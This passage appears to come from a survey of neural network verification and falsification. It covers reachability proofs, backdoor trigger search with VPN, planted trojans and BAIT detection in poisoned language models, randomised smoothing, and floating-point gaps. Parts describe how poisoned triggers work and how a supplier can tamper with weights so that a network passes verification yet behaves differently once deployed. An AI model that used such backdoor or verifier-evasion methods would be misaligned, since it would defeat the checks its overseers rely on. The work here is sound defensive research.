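On the car, FABRIC's two runs together took less than half the time of the forward analysis. On the aircraft, FABRIC was faster only when checking the forbidden region alone, and on the cart it was slower in every case. Akinwande and colleagues kept the backward part short because each backward step takes more computation than a forward one. They chose the division between forward and backward steps by hand and left finding the best one to future work. The tests measure how long it takes to prove that a system meets its specification, so they don't show how quickly the method would find a failure.

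### A robot that falls

Albool and Shoukry started from observed failures. They trained a controller for HalfCheetah, a running robot with 17 state variables and 6 actions, in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and ran it 50 times from different starting states. The robot fell in 8 of the runs, tipping forwards by more than 1 radian (57 degrees) without recovering. In one fall, it flipped onto its back and stayed there for the remaining 530 steps.

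For five of the falls, they asked which states up to 20 steps earlier (one second of simulated time) would also have led to a fall. BernBRS cannot analyse the simulator itself, so they replaced it with a surrogate that approximates each step by a linear function that is accurate near the recorded path. They then merged these functions with the controller into a single network, which has 40 layers for 20 steps.

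Each analysis covered one of two boxes around the recorded state. In the larger box, the robot's pitch could differ from the recorded value by up to 0.16 radians and its forward speed by up to 1.6 metres per second. Five falls, 20 starting points and two boxes gave 200 analyses, which took 12.4 hours on graphics processors. BernBRS divided each box into states certified to fall, states certified not to fall, and undecided states. No sampled state contradicted these certificates on the linear model.

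The certificates do not cover the simulator. When a foot touches or leaves the ground, the robot's motion changes abruptly, and a linear function fitted to one path cannot capture this change. Errors also grow with the number of steps. At some test points, the model's state variables reached about a million, which is impossible for a robot whose state is measured in metres and radians. For one of the five falls, the path used to build the linear model drifted from the recorded one by up to 1.6 times the half-width of the smaller box. For the other four, the drift was at most 0.04 times that half-width.

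Running the certified states in the simulator can show how much this matters. Albool and Shoukry drew 4,000 random states from each box and replayed those that BernBRS had certified as leading to a fall, but they do not report how many did. The recorded falls are confirmed failures of the controller, but the regions around them are proved only for the linear model.

### Hidden triggers in image classifiers

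In a backdoor attack, an attacker plants a failure during training by adding a small mark, called a trigger, to some of the training images and changing their labels to a chosen target. The trained network then works normally on ordinary images but gives the target label when the trigger is present. Ordinary test images do not contain the trigger, so normal testing misses the failure.

In *VPN*, Sun, Usman and colleagues turn the search for an unknown trigger into a series of verification queries. They take an image that the network classifies correctly, choose a small square in it, and let the pixels in that square take any values while the rest of the image stays fixed. The failure set contains the outputs in which the target label has the highest score. They then use a complete verifier to check whether any pixel values in the square produce an output in that set.

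If the verifier finds such values, they are only a candidate trigger, because a trigger has to work on many images. VPN pastes the square onto the other test images and runs the network on them. If too few predictions change to the target label, VPN excludes those exact pixel values and queries the verifier again. If the verifier finds nothing, VPN moves on to the next label, position or image. A 28 × 28 image has 676 positions for a 3 × 3 square, so ten labels make 6,760 combinations of position and label per image.

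VPN can also report that a network has no backdoor. The user sets k, the number of test images on which a trigger is allowed to fail. If k + 1 images have no working trigger at any position for any label, no trigger can meet the requirement. However, the published algorithm treats a search that times out the same as one that proves no trigger exists, so its report that a network has no backdoor is a proof only if no search timed out.

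Sun and colleagues poisoned four networks that classify digits, using a white square in the bottom right corner as the trigger and 7 as the target label. They ran VPN with the verifier Marabou on the two smallest networks, which have ten layers of 10 or 20 neurons. They set k so that a trigger had to work on only one of 16 images, so the search did not test whether triggers work widely. They measured how widely the triggers work afterwards, and tried them on two larger convolutional networks trained on the same poisoned data. The table shows how often each trigger produced the label 7.

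| Trigger found on | 10-neuron layers | 20-neuron layers | Convolutional, 75,000 parameters | Convolutional, 746,000 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-neuron layers | 95.7% | 85.8% | 57.9% | 39.9% |
| 10-neuron layers | 96.7% | 94.0% | 74.5% | 68.6% |
| 10-neuron layers | 96.7% | 93.7% | 64.4% | 80.1% |
| 20-neuron layers | 97.3% | 94.7% | 70.2% | 81.1% |

The attacker's own trigger worked on about 99% of images in all four networks. The triggers that VPN found sometimes differed from the original in pixel values or position, but they worked nearly as well on the small networks. They were weaker but still effective on the convolutional networks. The small networks served as surrogates, and testing the triggers on the larger networks confirmed that those had the weakness too.

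For traffic signs, the attacker's trigger was a Firefox logo and the target label was "turn right". With the verifier nnenum, VPN took 85 minutes to find a trigger on a convolutional network with about 140,000 parameters. This trigger changed just over 30% of the test images to the target label, compared with 100% for the logo. On a network with 494,000 parameters, VPN's trigger changed 60%.

Sun and colleagues also ran VPN on unpoisoned digit classifiers, and it found a trigger. The trigger made one small network label 57.3% of images as a 2, and another 68.2%, although only about a tenth of the digits are 2s. Such a trigger is therefore a real weakness, but it does not show that anyone tampered with the training data. Unlike the triggers from the poisoned networks, this one did not work on the convolutional networks. Sun and colleagues suggest that it has more to do with the structure of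 the small networks than with the data.

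## Comparing guarantees with attacks, testing and statistical certificates

Most searches for failures run the network on chosen or random inputs and check the outputs, without propagating constraints. This works on models far too large for the solvers and preimage methods described so far. A failure found this way is as real as one found by a solver, but a search that finds nothing usually proves very little. Randomised smoothing is an exception because it derives a guarantee from runs alone, though the guarantee covers an altered classifier and has a small probability of being wrong.

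### Gradient-based attacks

An attack turns the failure condition into a score and tries to raise it. For a digit classifier that should answer 7, the score could be y1 − y7, which reaches 0 when the network ranks 1 level with 7. The usual attack, projected gradient descent, works as follows:

1. Start from an input in the domain.
2. Compute the gradient of the score with respect to the input.
3. Take a small step in the direction that raises the score.
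4. If the step leaves the domain, move back to the nearest point inside it.
5. Stop if the output is in the failure set. Otherwise repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then try another start.

In the worked example, the gradient at (0.5, 0.25) is (2, 0), so the attack increases x1 and leaves x2 unchanged. Two moves of 0.25 lead to (1, 0.25), where y = 2, which is a counterexample for y ≥ 1.8. Any further move would leave the square, so step 4 undoes it and y stays at 2. The attack therefore finds no counterexample for y ≥ 2.4, and the run does not show whether another starting point would give a higher y.

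Very small changes to an image are often enough to make a classifier mislabel it. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) shows a photograph of a sloth that a network labels correctly with over 99% confidence. After a change of at most 0.0078 to each pixel, the network labels it a race car, again with over 99% confidence.

Simple attacks also compare well with verifiers at finding failures. In the 2026 verification competition, SuperSimple's plain attack found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner did with all its tools.

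A failed attack is much harder to interpret. Kohli and colleagues report that many models that looked robust against weak attacks got essentially no images right under stronger ones, which found failures the weak attacks had missed.

Attacks and proofs can also limit the same quantity from opposite sides. Kwiatkowska and Zhang define the maximal safe radius of an input as its distance to the nearest point where the network's decision changes. A successful attack at some distance gives an upper limit on this radius, and a proof that no closer input fails gives a lower limit. For y ≥ 1.8, the attack from (0.5, 0.25) ended 0.5 away from its start. An earlier point on its path, (0.9, 0.25), also fails, so the radius is at most 0.4, but only a proof can show that it is no smaller.

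### Random and guided testing

Random testing runs the network on inputs drawn from some distribution. If n independent tests find no failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on that distribution is below about 3/n. This only bounds the rate, so it can't prove that no failure exists, however large n is.

Guided testing uses earlier results to choose the next test. Kohli and colleagues describe two versions for reinforcement learning agents, which learn to act by trial and error. One searches directly for situations in which the agent earns little reward, without needing gradients. The other trains a second model to predict which situations will make the agent fail, and concentrates testing on those. The researchers report finding failures in minutes that random testing would have taken days to find or missed.

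They also found that agents that matched human performance on average at finding a goal in a maze failed completely on some surprisingly simple mazes. Random sampling almost never produced such mazes, and removing many of their walls did not help the agents much.

Guided testing loses random testing's only guarantee, a statistical bound on the failure rate, because its inputs no longer come from the original distribution. The share of guided tests that fail does not estimate that rate, and a run without failures does not bound it. Analysts who need the rate have to correct for how the search chose its inputs, as importance sampling does.

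### Inverting a network by optimisation

Network inversion also starts from a chosen output and looks for inputs that produce it, but it returns individual inputs rather than sets. The first of two methods in *Inverting Neural Networks* (Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues, 2026) starts from a random image and uses a gradient-guided root-finding algorithm to bring the output to the chosen values. It works on any network with usable gradients.

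The second method works backwards one layer at a time. It inverts the activation, then finds values for the previous layer that give the required result. There are usually many such values, because some combinations of a linear layer's inputs don't affect its output. The method chooses among them by adding a random amount of these combinations. It needs activations that have an inverse, which excludes the ReLU.

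Pattichis and colleagues tested both methods on digit classifiers. They used the first on two vision transformers, which label 95.7% and 99.8% of validation images correctly, and the second on networks with one, two and six layers. For each digit, they generated images for which the network gave that digit a probability of at least 0.9 and every other digit at most 0.1. The images look like random noise, except for some from the one-layer network. The abstention classifier was meant to prevent this failure, which occurs in networks with high accuracy on real digits.

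Running each generated image back through the network confirms that the network gives a confident answer for it. But neither published algorithm has a step that keeps the pixels within their allowed range, and an image outside that range is not a counterexample.

The worked example shows why the range matters. To invert y = 1.8, we can split the output equally between the two hidden neurons, 0.9 each. If we invert the ReLU only where it is positive, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 must both be 0.9, which gives the input (0.9, 0). Adding an amount to one hidden neuron and subtracting it from the other leaves y unchanged and changes only x2, so we recover part of the left edge of the failing strip.

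For y = 2.4, the same steps give x1 = 1.2, which is outside the square for every x2. These steps cover only the case in which both neurons are on, so they don't rule out an output of 2.4. Backward contraction covers every case, so its contradiction proves that no input in the square produces 2.4.

The backward method of Pattichis and colleagues can miss inputs that produce the chosen output, although they write that it generates all of them. These classifiers end with a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change those probabilities. Their inverse uses only one value for this constant, so it can miss the inputs that go with other values.

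### Searching for planted flaws

Planted flaws are useful for testing search methods because the person who planted them knows what the search should find. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 backdoors, also called trojans, in a classifier of everyday photographs. Four were triggered by a small patch, four by an overall visual style, and four by an ordinary object. For example, a fork makes the network answer "cicada".

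*Feature synthesis* builds a pattern from scratch that pushes the network towards a chosen label, in the hope that a person will recognise the trigger in it. Casper and colleagues tested nine such methods. For each method, 100 people looked at its images and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People were right 47% of the time with the best single method and 49% of the time with the images from all nine methods together, a difference well within the margin of error.

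The results behind these averages varied widely by trigger. With the best method, 98% of people identified the fork and 99% a sandwich, but only 1% identified a style based on jaguar fur. No method succeeded in revealing the styles. Casper and colleagues also tried 16 tools that highlight the important pixels of an existing image. Most struggled to beat a simple edge detector at marking a patch, even on images that contained it.

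In *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report a new record on the same network's 12 known trojans, though style trojans remained difficult. The competition also asked entrants to find four secret trojans, triggered by a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries found all four. Both compared the trojaned network with a clean one, which a buyer of a suspicious model may not have.

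*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives results on a much larger scale. It is the final report of TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, in which teams had to tell poisoned models from clean ones. The report describes trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach. This method uses optimisation to search for a small pattern that sends many inputs to one suspicious label, and flags the model if it finds one. VPN uses a solver to look for nearly the same kind of pattern.

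Each detector is scored by AUC, the chance that it gives a random poisoned model a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Trigger inversion results are listed for 17 rounds, and the best team reached at least 0.91 in 15 of them. The other two were an image round at 0.86 and a network traffic round at 0.71. These 17 rounds are a favourable selection, since trigger inversion performed acceptably in only somewhat more than half of all the rounds.

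For language models, the tool BAIT searches for the planted answer instead of the trigger. A model poisoned to produce a fixed sentence after a trigger often completes that sentence when given its first word, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries each word in the model's vocabulary as a first word and looks for an unusually predictable continuation. On 125 language models, about half of them poisoned, it reached an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for methods adapted from attacks.

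In those tests, the planted answer was a fixed piece of text. Reese and colleagues still describe language models as an unsolved problem, because a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. An AUC summarizes a detector's performance over a set of test models, so it does not prove that any particular model is clean. VPN can prove that no trigger of a given size exists, if none of its queries time out.

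### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing replaces the classifier with a vote. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, give the standard guarantee. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the winning label has a probability of at least p > 0.5, then no change to the input shorter than

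R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The length of a change is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two inputs.

Moving the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The formula comes from the worst case, where the winning label loses votes fastest because the boundary is flat and perpendicular to the direction of movement. If a share p of the cloud starts on the near side of this boundary, the boundary is exactly R from the cloud's centre, and the vote is tied when the centre reaches it.

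To apply this to the worked example, we label an input "failing" if y ≥ 1.8 and "safe" otherwise. At (0.5, 0.25) with σ = 0.25, about 94.5% of the noisy copies are safe, which gives a radius of just under 0.4. In practice, we must estimate p from samples and use a cautious lower limit. If we accept a 0.1% chance that the limit is wrong, the radius is typically about 0.35 with 1,000 samples and 0.38 with 10,000. Lin and colleagues give the usual number as 10,000 to 100,000 runs per input.

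The guarantee covers the vote, not the underlying network. Suppose a different network fails only within 0.01 of (0.5, 0.25). Fewer than one noisy copy in 1,000 lands there, so smoothing would certify a radius of nearly 0.8 around an input where the network itself fails. The certificate is correct, since the vote returns "safe" throughout that radius, but it protects users only if they deploy the vote.

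The vote has drawbacks besides the extra runs. Lin and colleagues show that the share of certified images drops sharply unless the developers trained the network on noisy inputs, which can lower its accuracy on clean ones. Their method avoids most of the runs by approximating how noise affects the network's scores and sampling from the approximation, which makes it up to 494 times as fast on small devices. They offer a theoretical argument that the certificates remain valid, but the confidence limit accounts only for sampling error, not for error in the approximation.

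*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to models that take an image and a text prompt and write an answer. Such a model rarely gives identically worded answers for two noisy copies of an image, so a second model sorts the answers into classes, such as harmful and harmless, and the votes are counted by class. The certificate covers changes to the image but not to the prompt. Seferis and colleagues also argue that a hundredth or a thousandth of the usual number of samples is enough, with little loss.

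They conclude that the radius remains valid if the sorting model is wrong less than half the time, but their proof assumes that the model mislabels harmful and harmless answers equally often. If it labelled 10% of harmful answers as harmless and never made the opposite mistake, only 88.9% of the answers would be harmless when the vote was 90% harmless, and the radius would be too large.

An attack on the smoothed classifier can check its certificates, because it should never succeed where a certificate holds. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tests a detector of malicious network traffic this way. It uses transfer attacks, which find harmful changes on a substitute model and then try them on the target, so the attacker does not need the target's weights. In every comparison, the share of inputs that withstood the attacks was higher than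 the certified share, by up to 30 percentage points. This is consistent with the certificates, but the gap does not measure how cautious they are, because the share that withstood the attacks counts only inputs that the detector had classified correctly, and a weak attack would also widen the gap.

A different kind of certificate needs neither a vote nor an error probability. If a network's output can change by at most K times the distance that the input moves, an input whose output is m away from the failure threshold is safe within a radius of m/K. We can find a valid K by multiplying together the largest factors by which each layer can stretch distances. In the worked example, each layer stretches distances by at most √2, so K = √2 × √2 = 2. At (0.5, 0.25) the output is 1, which is 0.8 below the threshold of 1.8, so no input closer than 0.8/2 = 0.4 fails. The attack found a failure at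 exactly 0.4, so the maximal safe radius is 0.4.

In an ordinary deep network, this product is usually so large that the radius is useless. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds and trains networks of up to 2 billion parameters from layers that preserve distances. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, the largest model labels 41.0% of the images correctly and certifies 22.4% at a radius of 1. Ordinary classifiers are far more accurate, but this method can't certify them after training. A radius of 1 is also small, because a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and a change of length 1 spread evenly over them alters each by less than 0.003.

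### What each answer proves

The table compares these methods with those that reason about sets of inputs. The sizes in the last column are examples from published tests, not limits.

| Method | What a reported failure proves | What finding none proves | Weights needed? | Scale reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward bounds | Nothing until a run confirms it | No input in the domain fails | Yes | 21.8 million parameters |
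| Backward contraction | Nothing until a run confirms it | No input in the domain fails, if the box is empty | Yes | 167,000 neurons |
| Outer preimage | Nothing until a run confirms it | No input in the domain fails, if the region is empty | Yes | 2.3 million parameters, special activations |
| Inner preimage | Every input in the region fails | Nothing | Yes | 2.3 million parameters, special activations |
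| Complete solver | The returned input fails | No input in the domain fails | Yes | 138 million parameters, some queries with one free pixel |
| Gradient attack or inversion | The input found fails | Nothing | Yes, except for transfer attacks | Any model with usable gradients |
| Search for planted flaws | The trigger works on the inputs tested | Nothing | Usually | Language models with 8 billion parameters |
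| Random testing | The input found fails | The failure rate is probably low | No | Any model that runs |
| Guided testing | The input found fails | Nothing | No | Any model that runs |
| Randomised smoothing | Nothing, if it cannot certify an input | The vote is stable within a radius, with a stated error probability | No | Vision-language models |
| Distance-based certificate | Nothing, if it cannot certify an input | The network's label is stable within a radius | Yes | 2 billion parameters, special design |

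The two thresholds in the worked example call for methods from different rows of this table. The attack finds an input with y ≥ 1.8, where interval contraction removes nothing. For y ≥ 2.4, contraction proves that no such input exists, which the attack's failure to find one could not establish.

### Which method to use

When a failure is likely, attack first. An attack usually takes seconds, and a single success ends the question of whether a failure exists.

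If the attack finds nothing and the input domain is a small neighbourhood of one input, forward bounds are the natural next step. Few neurons change state over a small region, so the bounds are nearly exact. For example, if x1 is within 0.05 of 0.5 and x2 is within 0.05 of 0.2, both neurons stay on and plain intervals give y ≤ 1.2, which rules out both failure sets without any backward step.

Backward deduction is more useful when the input domain is wide and the failure set is small. Forward bounds are loose over a wide domain, but a strict output condition can confine the neurons to narrow ranges and rule out most of the inputs, as y ≥ 2.4 did. Backward deduction also suits someone who wants a map of the failing inputs, since an attack returns only individual points.

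A complete solver suits a small network when the user needs a definite yes or no. Few methods improve on random testing for estimating a failure rate over a known input distribution, unless failures are very rare. Smoothing is an option for a classifier that is too large to verify with bounds, provided that its users can run it thousands of times per decision and will deploy the majority vote over those runs instead of the original classifier.

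### Do cheap attacks make proof unnecessary?

Someone who has run strong attacks on a model and found no failures may question what a proof would add. Attacks can test the full-size network that people will use. In the competition, a simple attack found most of the failures that the winner found. The properties that verifiers can prove are narrow, often covering only small changes to a single image, so a proof may take days and still not cover the inputs that matter. If the best available attack fails, a real attacker with the same tools will fail too.

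That last step assumes that attackers will never have better tools, which Kohli and colleagues' results under stronger attacks give reason to doubt. Some failures are also hard to find with gradients because the gradient is zero over most of the input domain. An example is the one-input network 100·ReLU(x − 0.99), with x between 0 and 1, where an output of 0.5 or more counts as a failure. The gradient is zero on 99% of the domain, so an attack with ten random starts has only about a 10% chance of finding a failure. Backward contraction inverts the ReLU and finds the exact failing region, x ≥ 0.995, in one step. A hidden trigger can be similarly hard to find, because it may not affect the output until most of it is present.

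On every property that the competition's winner proved, even a perfect attack would have found no failure and left open whether one existed. Whether a proof is worth the computation depends on how much harm a missed failure would do. Kwiatkowska and Zhang recommend certification for safety-critical and security-critical uses and, for other uses, diagnostic methods that need less computation. No verifier can yet analyse the largest models, so their developers can report only which attacks and tests the models have withstood.

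## Where the guarantee stops

A verifier proves a property of a mathematical description of a network. The proof applies to the software people use only if that software computes the same function, and it rules out harm only if the failure set contains every harmful output.

### Real numbers and rounded ones

Most proofs assume real numbers, but a computer stores only a limited number of digits and rounds after every operation. Suppose a computer keeps two significant digits and runs the worked example on the input (0.87, 0.29). The first neuron receives 1.16, which rounds to 1.2, and the second receives 0.58. Their sum, 1.78, rounds to 1.8, so this input is a failure if failure means y ≥ 1.8. The exact output is 1.74, so a proof about real numbers would correctly exclude the same input from the failures.

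The answer also depends on how the computer does the calculation. Both neurons are on at this input, so y equals 2·x1, and computing it that way gives 1.7.

Real computers keep about 7 digits in 32-bit arithmetic and 16 in 64-bit arithmetic, so their errors are much smaller, but they still occur in very simple sums. Tsao and Talbot give the example of (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3, which differs from 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) on a computer. The order in which a computer adds numbers can vary with the processor, the software library and the number of inputs it handles at once.

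*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that a verifier can be sound for a network computed with real numbers but unsound for the same network as deployed. It also shows that someone who controls a network's weights can make it pass verification but behave differently once deployed. None of the eight verifiers tested detected this reliably.

That danger comes from a supplier who tampers with the model. According to *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026), rounding matters much less in networks that nobody has tampered with. Murray searched for false certificates from a distance-based certifier that does its own calculations exactly. On three image classifiers, the search found them at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic, and between about 0.0004 and 0.009 in 16-bit arithmetic.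 At the distances people normally certify for these classifiers, 0.141 to 0.3, an attack on the 32-bit versions did not refute any test image's certificate, though it could have missed some false ones.

### Outward rounding and its cost

The standard remedy is to round each lower limit down and each upper limit up, as the solver JET does. In the two-digit example, the first neuron's value then lies in [1.1, 1.2]. Adding 0.58 gives [1.68, 1.78], which rounds to [1.6, 1.8]. This range contains the exact output and both computed outputs, but it also reaches the threshold, so the verifier can no longer prove that the input is harmless.

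Outward rounding can also be much slower. In Tsao and Talbot's test, PyRAT's CPU version, which rounds outwards, decided only one of the nine instances. They attribute this to the time spent repeatedly switching the CPU's rounding mode. The GPU version, which does not control rounding, decided three but got two wrong. The test was very small and the two versions ran on different hardware, so it doesn't isolate the effect of rounding.

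Even outward rounding does not cover every deployment. Szász and colleagues prove that the deployed network's result can fall outside the verifier's limits if the two add numbers in different orders. They suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard. The problem disappears if the deployed software always uses the same known order, precision and rounding rule, and the verifier follows them exactly. However, *TAO* (2025) notes that forcing runs to be reproducible slows them down and takes engineering effort. In the slides *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (February 2026), Szász announced a verifier that handles different orders of addition. The group was still preparing that work for publication.

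Another approach is to translate the network into a program and check it with software verification tools that account for rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for 912 problems. In its basic configuration, the tool ESBMC gave no wrong answers but solved only 162 problems. CBMC solved 371 correctly and got 121 wrong. The largest network in the benchmark has 170,000 parameters, according to Murray.

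Murray's method adds a term, D, to the distance-based certificate. For an allowed change of size ε, the correct label's lead must be greater than K·ε + D instead of K·ε. As before, K limits how fast the lead can shrink, while D limits how much rounding can change the lead for any input within ε. Measuring the rounding errors against a 64-bit copy of the network before deployment allows a smaller D. The table shows the percentage of test inputs certified for networks running in 32-bit arithmetic.

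| Task | Real numbers assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Clothing | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| Particle physics events | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| Everyday objects | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

The loss on everyday objects is large because these images have many more input values, which makes the whole input large compared with the change being certified. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input, while the margin they use up depends on the size of the change. The size of the network does not explain the loss, because the 62-class network has the same architecture and lost little.

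Linear bounds can lose more than this. With DeepPoly, the share of images of everyday objects that were both certified and correctly labelled fell from 41.3% to 3.0% once Murray accounted for most of the 32-bit rounding. With Murray's method, the share fell from 36.0% to 27.5%, although that method covered a larger set of changes. INVPROP and PREMAP use the same general kind of linear bounds, so accounting for rounding may shrink or grow their regions considerably.

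Both methods kept all their certificates in 64-bit arithmetic and lost them all in 16-bit arithmetic. Large language models commonly run in 16 bits or fewer. Many chips multiply 16-bit numbers but add the results in 32 bits, and Murray suggests that modelling this could make certificates possible again.

### A certificate for a distilled student

A proof about a surrogate, such as the linear model of the falling robot, has a similar limitation. Albool and Shoukry also used a surrogate to apply BernBRS to TinyBERT, a small language model they had trained to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They needed one because BernBRS can't analyse TinyBERT's four original transformer blocks.

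They therefore used distillation, which trains a "student" network to reproduce another network's outputs. Their student replaces only TinyBERT's last block and classifier. It has 3 attention heads (parallel attention calculations) instead of 12, and it uses Bernstein polynomials instead of the original nonlinear functions. It agreed with TinyBERT on 99.2% of 872 test sentences, disagreeing on about seven.

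The experiment drew 50 of these sentences at random and used the 43 that both networks labelled correctly. In each sentence, only the content word with the largest attention weight could vary. The student receives this word as 312 numbers, and each number could move by up to one standard deviation. BernBRS then searched for inputs that provably keep the correct label.

Albool and Shoukry tested the resulting regions with real words. They checked 21,619 candidate words against each sentence's box and found 6,321 substitutions that fell inside. BernBRS certified 6,320 of these on the student and left one undecided. When they ran TinyBERT itself on the changed sentences, all 6,321 kept their labels. For example, one review stayed positive when "ruthless" replaced "brutal" in a phrase about a form of charisma.

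The certificates cover only the student, as Albool and Shoukry state clearly. They observed TinyBERT's agreement only on the words they ran. The 6,321 successes are weaker evidence than the same number of independent tests would be, because the words come from only 43 sentences. If we count sentences instead, the 3/n rule from random testing gives an upper bound of about 7% on the share of such sentences that would contain a disagreement.

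The student also simplifies the effect of changing a word. The analysis keeps the numbers for all the other words fixed, but TinyBERT's first three blocks mix information between words, so a substitution changes those numbers too.

When only one word can change, running TinyBERT on all 21,619 candidates would be a simpler way to get a definite answer for that sentence and that list of words, without a student or any relaxation. This stops working when several words can change, because two free words give 467 million combinations and ten give more than 10⁴³. Proofs about whole regions would then be much more useful.

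To extend the certificate to TinyBERT, we would need a proven limit on how far the student's scores can differ from TinyBERT's anywhere in the box. If that limit were smaller than the student's lead for the correct label, TinyBERT would have to give the same label. Murray cites work that bounds such differences between a network and its compressed version. But here that would mean bounding TinyBERT's own attention calculation, which the student was meant to let us avoid.

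### Why attention loosens the bounds

Transformers use attention to combine information from different positions in the input. For each position i, the network computes a score sᵢ by multiplying the entries of two vectors, called a query and a key, and adding the products. It turns the scores into weights with the softmax function and uses them to average the positions' values vᵢ:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

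output = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ

An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by constant weights, so linear expressions stay linear, but in attention both factors of each product depend on the input, so the products are not linear. Suppose one entry of the query and one entry of the key each lie between −1 and 1. When both are 0, their product is 0, but the tightest linear bounds over the whole range allow anything from −1 to 1. An attention score sums many such products, so these errors accumulate.

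We lose more information at the softmax if we bound each weight separately. Suppose every score lies between −1 and 1 and every value is 1, so the output must be 1. With two positions, each weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88, so interval arithmetic puts the output between 0.24 and 1.76. With 1,000 positions, it puts the output between 0.14 and 7.3. The bounds are looser for the longer input because interval arithmetic ignores the constraint that the weights add up to 1.

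We can remove this error by treating the softmax as a whole. If the values are fixed, the average is largest when positions with large values have their highest possible scores and the rest have their lowest. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) uses exact optimisation of the softmax to tighten bounds for transformers. However, the errors in the scores remain, and later blocks add to them.

Attention also weakens backward contraction. An attention weight depends only on the differences between scores, so a limit on one weight doesn't limit its score unless we also have limits on the other scores. In a long input, each position usually contributes little to the average, so a condition on the output removes little from any one position's range, and wide layers cause the same problem.

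Text adds another difficulty because words are discrete. A box around the numbers that represent one word also contains points that represent no word. A failure at one of these points is a counterexample for the network's later layers, but no typed sentence can produce it.

These problems limit the size of the transformers that verifiers can handle. The vision transformers in the 2026 competition had at most 76,000 parameters, and the task was only to determine whether small changes to an image could alter its label. Even so, the winning verifier left many of the instances for these transformers undecided. A language model with 8 billion parameters is about 100,000 times as large. Distance-based certificates scale to billions of parameters only for specially designed image classifiers.

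### Why "harmful answer" is hard to specify

At each step, a language model outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary. A linear inequality can express that one token scores higher than another, but whether an answer is harmful depends on the whole text, the question and often who is asking, since instructions for taking a lock apart may help a locksmith or a burglar.

In principle, we could write the failure set as a union of sets, one for each harmful answer. A model that always picks the highest-scoring token gives a particular answer exactly when each of that answer's tokens has the highest score at its step. These conditions are linear inequalities on the scores, so one list of inequalities describes each set. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different texts of 100 tokens, and nobody can list the harmful ones.

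Many systems also choose tokens at random according to their probabilities. The softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so every possible answer can occur unless the system excludes some tokens. The requirement then has to limit the probability of a harmful answer, which low probability estimation can estimate but not bound. PCTL, a logic that *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies to generated text, can express such limits over a fixed number of steps, but someone still has to define which texts count as harmful.

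One solution is to train a second network to rate answers for harm and attach it to the model. The failure set is then a single inequality, such as a rating of at least 0.5. A successful proof would show that no prompt in the input domain produces an answer rated that high. The model could still give any harmful answer that the second network rates below the threshold.

We would therefore also have to trust the classifier, its training data and the people who labelled that data. Good results on ordinary answers would not be enough, because developers who repeatedly adjust the model until the proof succeeds may remove the harmful answers that the classifier recognises and leave the ones it misses. Classifiers also make confident mistakes on unusual inputs, as with the sloth classified as a race car. A person would have to read each counterexample before calling it a failure, since it might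 be a harmless answer that the classifier wrongly rated as harmful.

Some requirements for language models are much easier to state. A system could forbid a model from deleting files outside one folder or sending money to an account not on a list. An ordinary program can check each proposed action against these rules, so nobody has to prove that the model will never propose a forbidden one.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

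*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes extending formal guarantees to advanced AI systems. The framework needs a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof others can check. The proof can bound the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. It can also cover a proposed plan or program, which avoids analysing the large network that produced it.

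One argument for this approach is that a capable system may meet many situations that nobody tested. Another is that checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so people could let an untrusted AI system search for both a plan and its proof, and rely only on a small program that checks the result.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, whereas the most serious threats from AI involve the physical world. Nobody has a complete set of rules for biology or human behaviour, or could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to use one. On this view, a proof that a plan is safe would mostly reflect the assumptions in the world model.

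Supporters can answer that a world model does not have to be complete, as long as it allows for everything that could happen. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second takes one second to react, and its brakes then slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 60 metres to stop. If we assume the brakes slow it by only 3 metres per second every second, to allow for a wet road, it needs 87 metres. A proof based on the longer distance also holds on a dry road, but neither proof covers ice, where the car may slow even less.

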